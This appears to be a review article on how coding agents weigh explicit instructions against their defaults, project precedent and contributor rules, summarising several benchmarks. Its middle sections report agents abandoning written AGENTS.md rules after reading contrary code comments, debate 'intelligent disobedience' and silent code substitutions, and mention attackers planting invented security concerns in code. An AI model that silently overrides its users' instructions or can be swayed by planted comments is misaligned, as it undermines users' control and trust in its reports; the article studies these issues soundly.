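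A fairer test would use options that are equally easy. Returning an ID as a string takes hardly more effort than returning a number, and in the task manager that Zhu and colleagues built, agents nearly always followed a written rule over the default. Opposing a default may therefore reduce compliance only slightly when the rules are clear, easy to follow and few. Each agent in that experiment had one such rule and one endpoint to write, while agents in *Harness-IF* had to track at least 25 rules over several turns.

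*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding difficulty constant by looking at the format of text answers. It took a model's unprompted answer to each question as the default. A ban on lists opposed the default if that answer contained a bulleted list and matched it if the answer was plain prose.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Requirements that opposed the default | Requirements that matched it | Difference |
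|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement per prompt | 86.8% met | 91.3% met | 4.5 points |
| Three requirements per prompt | 84.1% met | 87.3% met | 3.3 points |

These differences compare opposing requirements directly with matching ones, so the comparable figure in *Harness-IF* is the 12-point contrast, not the 5.81-point gap. The differences here are much smaller, which would make sense if difficulty explains a good part of the contrast in coding tasks. But this comparison covers one model writing single answers, and one unprompted answer per question is a rough guide to a default. The requirements in the two columns were also not exact counterparts.

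Some defaults are also harder to override than others. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests only instructions that go against common training data. Experts wrote the first examples, and language models then generated many more, which people reviewed. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct followed 85% of the English requests for code without comments but only 22% of those for unusual text formatting, such as ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. The version of the model that reasons before answering did much better on formatting (58%) but not on comments (80%), where the default was already easy to override.

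The problem persists in newer models. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on office and personal tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks added instructions to act differently than the model usually would, for example by sending a text message after answering an email. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the model achieved the right result and reported it properly but broke an instruction. A test that checked only results would have counted those attempts as successes.

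That percentage does not show how often agents break such instructions in ordinary use, because the instructions were written to make a reference model fail. The models also had different strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the requirements about when to ask for clarification, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most reliable at following the prescribed order.

### Which instruction wins a conflict

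The main tasks in *Harness-IF* show how often agents follow rules from different places, but not which place takes precedence when two rules conflict. Huang and colleagues tested this in a separate pilot with nine models, most of them older than those in the main test. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the two rules of a pair in different places. In other sessions they swapped the rules, so that a model's preference for one rule would not bias the comparison between places. Software scored all 916 runs, and 889 had a clear winner.

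| Place | Average rank (1 is strongest) | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | 0.65 |
| User's request | 2.22 | 0.60 |
| System prompt | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| Tool description | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Skill description | 4.56 | −1.29 |

The strengths come from a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into a score for each contestant. If two places have strengths *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that the first one wins is

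1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

where *e* ≈ 2.718. A rule in the project file should beat an opposing rule in a skill description about 87% of the time, and one in a tool description about 76% of the time. Between the user's request and the project file, the chance is close to 50%.

That tie conflicts with the published guidance. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, tells developers that a user's explicit request overrides everything in the file. The format cannot enforce this, so whether the request takes priority depends on the model. The request also comes last in the model's input, so models would have followed it over the file if they simply favoured the most recent instruction.

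CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message, so it has the same formal rank as the request, which could explain part of the tie. But a system prompt, which ranks above both, did no better. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that when instruction files contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and advises developers to remove outdated or conflicting rules.

Xu and Wu cite the finding that project files outrank tool descriptions to support their view that agents put instructions ahead of tool output. The support is indirect because the pilot did not test rules placed in tool output. A tool description is an explanation of how to use a tool, and the model receives it before starting work.

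Agents can also follow most of the rules in a place that loses conflicts, as long as nothing contradicts those rules. In the main tasks, they followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in the system prompt. The two places held different rules, so this difference doesn't show that skill descriptions work better.

The order of the three levels stayed the same when the researchers left out any one model or any one pair of rules. But only six of the nine models individually showed exactly that order, and four pairs of style rules are a narrow test. A developer whose request contradicts CLAUDE.md can't count on the model to follow the request. Saying explicitly that the request replaces the rule in the file may help, but the pilot did not test this.

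## Explicit requirements that conflict with good practice

Returning IDs as strings is as good a practice as returning them as numbers, but other instructions require code that most programmers would advise against, such as a password written directly into a source file. These instructions usually oppose a model's default, and opposing a default lowered compliance in all twelve models that Huang and colleagues tested. The model may also have learned in training that the requested code is wrong.

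### A request not to repeat imports

The conflict can be over something as minor as import statements, the lines in a Python file that load libraries. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) examines failures in real conversations about code. In one of them, a user began with a list of rules, including not to repeat import statements, and the model confirmed each rule. The user then pasted in some code and reminded the model to assume that all imports existed, but the model included them when it rewrote the code.

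Including imports is normally good practice, because code won't run on its own without them. This user already had them, so the extra lines were only a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to a "generative bias" that overrode the instruction to leave them out. But the model broke several other rules in the same reply, including one to explain its solution before writing code, so it may simply have lost track of its instructions.

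Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots broke prohibitions much less often than they omitted requirements. In a sample drawn from 378 conversations with older chatbots, the rates were 3.22% for broken prohibitions and 38.35% for omitted requirements. When six newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked with a simulated user for up to 11 turns, the rates were 1.08% to 5.50% for broken prohibitions and 50% to 79% for omitted requirements.

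Many conversations contained no prohibitions, so a rate of 3.22% does not mean that models obeyed prohibitions 97% of the time. The figures also don't separate prohibitions that go against good practice from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues kept the user's lasting requirements in a separate list and checked each new request against it. Omissions fell by 4 to 13 percentage points in the three models with reported figures, which suggests that losing track of instructions causes part of the problem. Broken prohibitions halved, but judging from the percentages there were very few of them, probably four before the change and two after it for GPT-4o.

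### Rules that oppose security or privacy

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested instructions with more serious consequences. They put a rule in AGENTS.md, which the OpenCode harness adds to the system prompt. Each rule favoured one side of a trade-off, and other runs used the opposite rule.

| Trade-off | Rule that opposes security or privacy | Opposite rule |
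|---|---|---|
| Utility or privacy | Send user records to a data pipeline unchanged | Anonymize the records first |
| Convenience or security | Write test-account passwords into the source code | Keep the passwords out of the source code |
| Efficiency or security | Rely on a login check that another system has already made | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

The experiment tested three small models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1). Each model completed ten runs per condition, and in each run the agent handled 12 coding requests in random order. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's informal suggestion to a notice about an outside regulator. To detect violations, software searched the agent's code for patterns such as `anonymize=True`.

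Without the comments, the agents mostly obeyed the rules, including those that conflict with good practice. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never anonymized records when AGENTS.md had a rule against it. Any preference they had for privacy was too weak by itself to override a written rule.

The comments changed this, mostly in one direction. GPT-5 mini went from never violating the rule to send records unchanged to breaking it almost every time, and Haiku 4.5 also broke it often. Both models increasingly left out the passwords as a run went on. In the efficiency test, GPT-5 mini added the forbidden login check in 100% of runs by the ninth request. That figure comes from at most ten runs, so the true rate could be as low as about 70%. When the rule protected security or privacy and the comments argued against it, these two models still followed the rule nearly every time.

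The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end cannot explain the rise. Saebo and colleagues point out that by then the agent had read more of the comments. It had also written more code that broke the rule, and may have treated that code as precedent.

The other results are less consistent. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the efficiency rule, even when comments argued against it. Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs, but on every request in that run. Its clearest violations were of the explicit rule to anonymize personal data, which it sent unchanged when comments argued that anonymizing made the data less useful. The three models therefore do not all prefer privacy over usefulness.

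### Values, new information and forgotten steps

Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to learned values. In their view, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 give more weight to security and privacy than to convenience or utility, so arguments for security and privacy sway them more easily.

Forgetting may instead explain part of the result. The convenience rule required an agent to add a block of passwords to each file, and the software counted a missing block as a violation of that rule but as compliance with the opposite one. An agent that forgot the block would therefore appear to value security. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the convenience rule increasingly often even without the comments. A judge model did not confirm that these violations were deliberate, so Saebo and colleagues suspect a failure of capability. The high rate of omitted requirements in the conversations Zhang and colleagues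 studied makes this explanation more plausible.

Forgetting does not explain the violations in the other two tests. The data pipeline requires a value for `anonymize`, so the agent had to choose one. In the efficiency test, GPT-5 mini broke the rule by adding a login check, which takes more work than leaving it out. The judge also classified these violations as deliberate.

A general inability to follow instructions under pressure is also unlikely, at least for GPT-5 mini. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on managing a simulated stock portfolio for 30 steps. The system prompt told it to maximize profit, while later messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-5 mini and the other newer models barely drifted from the profit goal. In a separate test, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, and GPT-5 mini followed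 the system prompt in all ten runs.

Ambiguity did affect GPT-5 mini in one of these experiments, where it took over a portfolio from a weaker model that had drifted. GPT-5 mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The AGENTS.md files that Saebo and colleagues wrote were 100 to 300 lines long and gave an example for each module, so they left little doubt about what the rule required, though an agent could still doubt whether the rule was current.

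A more favourable explanation is that the agents reasonably treated the comments as newer information. A programmer who found a legal notice in the code might also stop following an older rule, at least until someone clarified it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a coding assistant should act in line with relevant code comments as well as AGENTS.md. Askell and colleagues write that Claude can be less wary of content of uncertain origin when that content calls for more caution rather than less. They are discussing messages in a conversation, but a model that applied the same principle to code comments would show much the same asymmetry.

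The experiment cannot separate this explanation from learned values. A model may give more weight to security warnings because its developer trained it to. The comments may also have differed in how persuasive they were, because a warning about breaking the law is a stronger argument than a complaint about slow code. Saebo and colleagues do not report checking whether the two sets were equally persuasive.

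They acknowledge that all three trade-offs involve safety in some way, so the results may not extend to ordinary conventions. Researchers could test this with a rule that requires string IDs and equally official comments that argue for numeric IDs. If agents abandoned that rule just as often, the original result could be explained without a special attachment to security. Larger and newer models would also need testing.

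### When departing from an instruction is justified

Researchers call it "intelligent disobedience" when an assistant overrides an instruction to prevent harm, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its owner into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues for AI systems that can recognise when an order may lead to harm or failure and intervene. The person giving the order may not know about the danger, and the harm may also fall on people who had no say, such as customers whose records go into a data pipeline.

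However, a coding agent often knows less about the situation than the person instructing it. For example, passwords in the source code might open only a test system. In the privacy experiment, AGENTS.md described a legal agreement that authorised the use of raw data, and the agent could not check the agreement or the comments disputing it. Attackers can also exploit an agent's readiness to disobey. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to add code to a project could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

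Disobedience can also prevent harm but leave the work undone. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models the problem as a game between a person who leads and an assistant who follows, each with different information. The game can lead to a "safety trap", where the assistant keeps avoiding harm but the person never reaches the goal. An agent that always left out the test passwords, and offered no other way to run the tests, would create this trap.

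Anthropic and OpenAI both generally want their models to follow instructions in ordinary work. According to Askell and colleagues, Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should then try to fix it that way. It should generally follow a company's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but give the company less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instructions could be. OpenAI similarly allows a model to push back politely but tells it to respect the user's final decision. The model must also stay within the agreed scope of a task, even when exceeding that scope seems to be in the user's interest.

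OpenAI has revised the Spec since that version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update and mention no change to these principles, but they do not list some of the update's small edits.

An agent has hardly any reason to depart from an explicit instruction about most coding conventions. If a user wants numeric IDs, an older library or no repeated imports, any harm is mainly to the project, and the user can change the decision later. The agent has more reason to depart from an instruction when the harm would affect other people, would be hard to reverse, and the user seems to have overlooked it. Among the three tests, sending out personal data comes closest to this, since nobody can reliably recall data once it has left the system. Even then, the agent can usually ask before it sends anything.

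### Open objections and silent substitutions

How an agent departs from an instruction matters as much as whether it does. If AGENTS.md requires storing passwords in the source code, an agent that considers this unsafe has several options.

| What the agent does | Resulting code | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complies and objects | Contains the passwords | The agent considers them a risk |
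| Declines openly | Leaves the passwords out | The agent has not met the requirement |
| Substitutes silently | Loads the passwords from a separate secure store | Nothing, unless the user reads the code or something fails |

If an assistant objects to a requirement openly, the user can answer in one message, perhaps by explaining that the passwords are harmless. Even when a silent substitute is better code, the user may discover it only when the automated tests cannot find the passwords. Later agents may also copy the substitute as precedent.

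OpenAI's Spec includes an example with lower stakes. A developer has a function that finds the smallest number in a list and asks for type annotations, which state what kind of data the function handles. The function starts its search at zero, so it wrongly returns zero for any list of positive numbers. According to the Spec, a model in a chat should add the annotations, leave the bug in place and point it out. If the developer has asked for code alone, the model should still leave the bug rather than silently fix it, and should add no comment, because another program may use the output directly.

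Under the constitution, Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines all or part of a task. It need not give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't doing what the user asked. It should also not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. OpenAI's Spec likewise forbids a model from pursuing goals covertly unless someone has explicitly instructed it to.

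Instructions can make it harder for an agent to be open about its concerns. The AGENTS.md file that required raw user records also prohibited adding privacy warnings. An agent that read this ban as covering only the code could still raise its concern in its reply to the user.

Studies of instruction following often ignore whether an agent disclosed its departure from the instructions. *Wink* (2026), which classifies misbehavior in coding agents, counts any deviation from the user's requirements as "specification drift". Saebo and colleagues used a pattern search that gave the same score to an agent that explained its departure and one that hid it, and left outright refusals out of the score. In at least some of its replies, Grok told users that it was exporting records without anonymizing them, so they could have caught the violation, but only by reading the reply before the data went out.

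Researchers could score disclosure separately by checking whether the final reply mentions each departure. Xu and Wu made a similar check for outdated rules, which Codex CLI rarely reported until they added an instruction to do so. A team could likewise instruct an agent to name any requirement it has not followed because it considers the requirement unsafe. Nobody has yet tested whether this works when the agent has deliberately broken the rule.

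## Project contribution rules that tests do not check

Large open-source projects publish rules for contributors on code style, documentation, commit messages and changelogs (lists of what changed in each release). Agents often break these rules in patches that pass every test.

Tests only check what the code does, so a patch can pass them with a commit message that breaks the project's rules or without a changelog entry. Python mostly ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so a missing one rarely makes a test fail. A patch that adds a banned dependency also passes if the test environment has that library installed.

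*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench in which an agent fixed an issue in the web framework Django. The patch passed the full test suite but broke a rule in Django's contributor documentation. It used the assertion `self.assertTrue(all(...))`, and the documentation requires `assertIs(..., True)` for checking true-or-false values.

The rule is useful because `assertTrue` accepts anything Python counts as true, such as the number 1, while `assertIs(..., True)` accepts only `True` itself. Here both assertions would pass and fail on the same code, because `all()` always returns `True` or `False`, so only a reviewer or a program that inspects the source can find the violation.

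### Default, ignorance or neglect

The Django patch does not show why the agent wrote `assertTrue`. If the agent did not know the rule, it may have used its default or copied an older test. If it knew the rule, it may have neglected to follow it, or a strong default may have overridden it. Running the same task without the rule and then with it narrows the possibilities.

| Rule withheld | Rule supplied | Likely explanation |
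|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | Agent complies | The default or the existing code already agrees with the rule |
| Agent breaks the rule | Agent complies | Ignorance: the agent follows the rule once it knows it |
| Agent breaks the rule | Agent breaks the rule | Neglect, a default that overrides the rule, or inability to do what it requires |

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task combines a bug with a rule derived from a real code review. In one task, the agent has to make a data library raise an error for unsupported data types, and the rule requires the error message to name the type. One test checks the fix and another checks the rule.

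Among GPT-5.5's working fixes, 54.6% met the rule when the agent had not been given it, and 70.5% met it when the agent had. Not knowing the rule therefore accounts for roughly 16 percentage points of the failures. The 29.5% of fixes that still broke the rule did so because the agent neglected it, let a default override it, or was unable to follow it. This split is approximate because each condition was run only once and the two percentages cover slightly different sets of working fixes.

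The other three models gained between 10 and 26 points. Across all four, 221 of 644 working fixes still broke a rule that the agent had been given. Some of these rules were probably just hard to meet. GPT-5.5 met 82% of the rules about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, but only 63% of those that required a fix to cover more than the reported case.

Supplying a rule may also have reduced the share of fixes that worked, which fell from 71.6% to 61.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers excluded review comments about formatting, naming and documentation, so these rates may not apply to the rules most common in style guides.

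### Turning documents into automatic checks

Dang and colleagues covered a much wider range of rules with SWE-CC, a benchmark built from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. Claude Opus 5 split the documentation, pull-request templates and files such as AGENTS.md into 1,759 individual rules. The researchers kept the 823 mandatory rules that left evidence in an agent's work, and Claude then wrote a short program to check each one.

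Each program first finds everything the rule applies to, then checks each item. For example, Django requires the subject line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a period. The program for this rule finds every commit the agent made and checks that the subject line ends with a period and that its leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made". Its results matched a reader's judgments on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

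Other checks are less reliable. Two reviewers examined a sample of 150 checks, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of all 823 are correct. Many checks rely on an approximation such as the verb list, but excluding these checks changed each model's compliance rate by at most 4.7 points.

No single set of defaults could satisfy the rules of all 12 projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits it. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project.

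The researchers tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Besides fixing the issue, the agent had to commit its work and write a pull-request description. In one condition, the prompt included a link to the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them before starting. In the other, it included an instruction to read a local file containing the extracted rules.

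| Model, average of two harnesses | Rules followed, with link | Rules followed, with file | Issues resolved, with link | Issues resolved, with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63% | 69% | 94% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 60% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 68% | 83% | 81% |

With the link, agents resolved 83% of issues on average but followed only 57% of the applicable rules that the programs could judge. The file raised compliance by about nine points and hardly changed the share of issues resolved.

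Most agents given the link never saw the rules, often because they did not follow an instruction to read them. They tried to open the guidelines in only 29% of runs and retrieved any rule text in 13%, partly because the harness cut off long output. They may also have remembered some rules from training, since the documents are public.

The file removed most of this problem because agents opened it in 92% of runs. Kimi K2.5 was the exception. In mini-SWE-agent, it opened the file in only 43% of runs, and its compliance rose by one point.

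### Which rules agents break most

The effect of the file varied greatly between kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Followed, with link | Followed, with file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose any AI tools used | 18% | 29% |
| Pull requests and releases | Add a changelog entry | 38% | 55% |
| Code quality | Pass the project's linters | 41% | 55% |
| Commits | Use the past tense in subject lines | 62% | 89% |
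| Documentation | Give every public function a docstring | 62% | 62% |
| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` | 69% | 73% |
| Specialized changes | Keep data files under about 100 kB | 72% | 72% |
| Language and framework style | Do not raise the bare `Exception` class | 84% | 86% |

Agents followed nearly all the commit rules once they had the file, so most of their earlier violations came from not knowing the rules. They followed most style rules even without the file. Dang and colleagues attribute this to training on idiomatic code, which would mean that the models' defaults already match those rules.

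Compliance with the documentation rules did not improve, which suggests that agents ignored the rules, that they could not follow them, or that the checks were faulty. But agents with the file also edited more documentation, so more of these rules applied to their work and the two compliance percentages are not strictly comparable.

The figures for AI-assisted contributions look worse than they should because 18 of the 823 checks, most of them in this category, require something from a person, such as certifying that they have read the change. An agent working alone can apparently fail these checks but not pass them. The category accounts for about a fifth of all judgments and 40% of the violations in the runs with the link. The paper's counts imply that average compliance without this category would be about 67% with the link and 75% with the file.

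The paper finds that 50.3% of violations in resolved tasks concern the agent's working process, such as failing to run the test suite before committing, rather than the finished patch. But the researchers also count rules about disclosing how the work was done as process rules, so missing disclosures may make up much of that half.

A compliance rate can also favour an agent that does less. In one comparison, a one-line commit with no pull-request text met all six rules that applied to it. A fuller submission with a description and release notes scored lower because it met 23 of the 24 that applied.

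### Rules quoted in AGENTS.md

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined projects' rules for AI contributors using 106 issues from 49 projects. On their own, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs. Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 occurred when the agent never opened that file.

Those numbers suggest that the agents didn't know the rules, but can't show whether the agents would have followed the rules if they had read them. To test this, the researchers quoted the rule in AGENTS.md in other runs and made sure the harness loaded the file at the start.

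| Agent | Disclosed AI use, without and with the quoted rule | Ran a required check, without and with the quoted rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 37%, 77% | 42%, 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 23%, 20% | 54%, 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17%, 60% | 4%, 8% |

Three of the four agents omitted many disclosures because they lacked information about the requirement. DeepSeek, the fourth, did not improve. DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes credited their work to Claude, which counted as a violation.

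Quoting the rule to agents made almost no difference to whether they ran the required checks, such as a project's tests. With or without the rule, GPT-5.5 nearly always ran a check and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever did. When the researchers followed up an unaided run with a message naming the violated rule, the agents ran a check in 58 of 62 cases. Most of the failures therefore came from agents that could run a check but neglected the quoted rule or kept to a default of not running one.

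The paper's summary lists both the quoted rule and the follow-up message as restoring compliance on checks, but in its results only the message did. Each percentage in the table comes from about 25 to 30 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Some projects ban AI contributions altogether. Even when the ban was quoted in AGENTS.md, agents refused to contribute in only 3 of 116 runs. The user had asked for a fix, and the agent could obey the ban only by not delivering one, so neglect is too simple an explanation.

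### Finding a project's rules in advance

Agents rarely look for rules themselves, so another approach is to collect them before the work starts. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects both written rules and unwritten conventions. It extracts written rules from contribution guides, configuration files and automated workflows. For unwritten conventions, it forms a hypothesis from a few examples and tests it on the rest of the relevant code.

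The paper illustrates this with Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Jinja's `first` and `random` functions return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. RepoNorm might start with the rule that every function that reduces a list to one value does the same. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm would then narrow the rule to functions that select an item from the list, such as `first`, `last` and `max`.

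A further step checks each candidate rule against the code and, if necessary, the project's Git history. Accepted rules go into files organized by the part of the repository they cover. Each entry gives the required behavior, the files it applies to, and any conditions or exceptions.

To test RepoNorm, the researchers built RepoNormBench, a set of 121 tasks that each add a feature to one of 14 versions of six Python projects. Its 160 reference norms fall into 11 categories. Six concern the contribution itself: tests, documentation, changelogs, notes on changes within the code, style and typing. The other five concern behavior: runtime behavior, public exports, public interfaces, compatibility and dependencies.

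In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja function. It wrote tests, updated the function's documentation and noted the change there. Its patch passed all 171 functional checks but had no changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires. The agent may have copied the other steps from nearby code without reading the guide, or read the guide and missed the changelog requirement.

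Three models attempted every task under three conditions: with nothing extra, with general repository documentation generated by a system called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's files. The compliance score is the share of applicable norms the agent followed in each task, averaged over the tasks.

| Model and measure | Nothing extra | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash: contribution norms followed | 34% | 35% | 49% |
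| DeepSeek V4 Flash: functional tests passed | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash: contribution norms followed | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash: functional tests passed | 45% | 45% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: contribution norms followed | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: functional tests passed | 31% | 37% | 36% |

RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 points. The models already followed 88% to 96% of the behavioral norms without help, and those rates changed little. Across all categories, the gain was about 5 to 7 points. General documentation did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement seems to come from stating the norms rather than giving the agent more to read.

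Functional success was 6 to 9 points higher with RepoNorm than with nothing extra, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Few patches both passed the tests and followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek's did so in 10 of the 121 tasks with RepoNorm, compared with 4 without it. RepoNorm increased the tokens used for coding by about a third across the three models.

The gains show that agents broke some norms because they had not seen them. This may also explain some of the remaining violations, since RepoNorm's files fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly covered another 28, and an agent could skip the relevant page. Giving agents every norm that applies to their task would give a much better estimate of how often they ignore norms they have seen.

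### Conventions in company code

In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured whether code followed company projects' conventions separately from whether it worked. Their benchmark, PACE-Bench, has 43 large tasks from enterprise repositories. The reference solutions change a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest average functional score, 78 out of 100, but fully completed only 6 of the 43 tasks.

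Its code scored 94 out of 100 for naming but only 58 for following conventions and 47 for delivering tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored similarly, with 90, 55 and 50. An overall quality score would hide how much weaker the agents were on conventions than on names. The benchmark did not compare runs with and without the conventions written down, so its results cannot show whether the agents didn't know the conventions or knew them and didn't follow them.

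### What maintainers reject

A broken rule matters more if it stops a project from accepting the patch. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 agent-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an agent had written each patch they reviewed.

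Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to adjust for the inconsistency. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches.

Maintainers rejected patches that failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The last category includes both verbose code and departures from the project's standards, so the study cannot show how often a convention alone caused a rejection. It probably undercounts violations, because maintainers had no linter results and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. On the other hand, the agents had no chance to respond to review comments, as human contributors usually do.

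METR suspects that better prompting could fix many of the departures from project standards, but did not test this. If prompting did fix them, that would suggest the models had lacked information about those standards.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) covers a much smaller sample in more detail. METR's own staff examined 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for two projects with strict standards and judged none of them ready to merge. Only four had passed the projects' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting, linting or typing problems, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that these four patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

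Public records of rejected pull requests rarely mention conventions. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), style or formatting accounted for 3.7% of rejections, and failed or missing tests for 4.1%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 3% to incorrect code. It also found some that did not meet a project's legal requirements, such as signing a contributor agreement.

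Few rejections are attributed to errors either, so the low figures for convention violations do not show that conventions are unimportant. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 17.3% of 306 rejected fixes had been inactive for a long time, while 5.6% were incorrect. Most of the rejected security-related pull requests had no stated reason or had gone inactive. Maintainers can also correct the formatting themselves or ask for a revision, and if they then merge the patch, it does not appear among the rejections.

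## How to measure a default against an instruction

A team can find out whether an agent will follow the team's ID format by running the agent many times on copies of the team's repository. The procedure below adapts Zhu and colleagues' design and adds conditions they did not test.

### Setting up the runs

The team needs a small coding assignment that makes the agent choose an ID format, such as adding an endpoint that returns one task. The hidden tests must accept both formats. A separate program then reads the new code and records which format the agent used. Somebody should check the program's results against a sample of the agent's code, because some code will contain both formats or neither.

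Each source of influence should point towards numbers in some runs and towards strings in others.

| What varies | One direction | Other direction | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No endpoints and no rule | (none) | The default |
| Code | All endpoints return numbers | All endpoints return strings | The effect of uniform precedent |
| Mixed code | One endpoint returns strings, the rest numbers | One endpoint returns numbers, the rest strings | Whether the default still matters when the code is divided |
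| Rule | The rule requires numbers | The rule requires strings | The effect of a rule without precedent |
| Rule against code | The rule requires strings, the code uses numbers | The rule requires numbers, the code uses strings | Which one the agent follows |

At 15 runs each, these nine conditions take 135 sessions.

To measure the default, the team removes the endpoints and any rule about IDs. Huang and colleagues similarly withheld rules to find the defaults behind their against-prior accuracy score. A general request to follow existing conventions is also a cue, even in the user's own instruction file, so the team should either omit it from every condition or run each condition with and without it.

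The mixed conditions need several versions that vary whether one or two files use the less common format, and which files those are. In the task manager, moving a single example completely changed some agents' choices. The team can also vary the rule by adding or removing a statement of priority, or by moving the rule from the request to the instruction file.

Every run should start in a new session with a fresh copy of the repository, because the assistant could imitate code left by an earlier run. The team should run each condition once in random order, then repeat the whole set in a new order. If the model or harness changes partway through, the change will then affect all conditions about equally.

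### Scoring and uncertainty

Correctness and rule-following need separate scores. Suppose a rule requires code to return strings, 12 of 15 runs pass the tests, and 9 of those 12 return strings. The agent followed the rule in 75% of its working code, which is the figure a team needs when studying the agent's preferences. A team deciding whether to rely on the rule needs the share of all runs that produced working code that followed it, which is only 60%.

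A result of 0 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent uses strings with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no strings is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 15, this is about 5%, so an agent that uses strings almost a fifth of the time will score 0 of 15 in about one experiment in 20. As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs with no strings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 20% for 15 runs, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300.

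Small differences between conditions are also hard to detect. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if two conditions had the same true rate. For 0 of 15 against 4 of 15, the probability is about 10%, so the difference could easily be chance. For 0 of 15 against 5 of 15, it is about 4%.

The sample size is the number of sessions, because decisions within a session are not independent. Running more sessions on the same task reduces uncertainty only about that task, so the team also has to vary the task to learn about the convention in general.

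### Comparing sources in log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing influences. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12, though both are ten points. Log-odds put such changes on one scale:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

Log-odds also have a theoretical basis. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, and in log-odds it becomes addition:

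log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + ln(*P*(evidence | hypothesis) / *P*(evidence | alternative))

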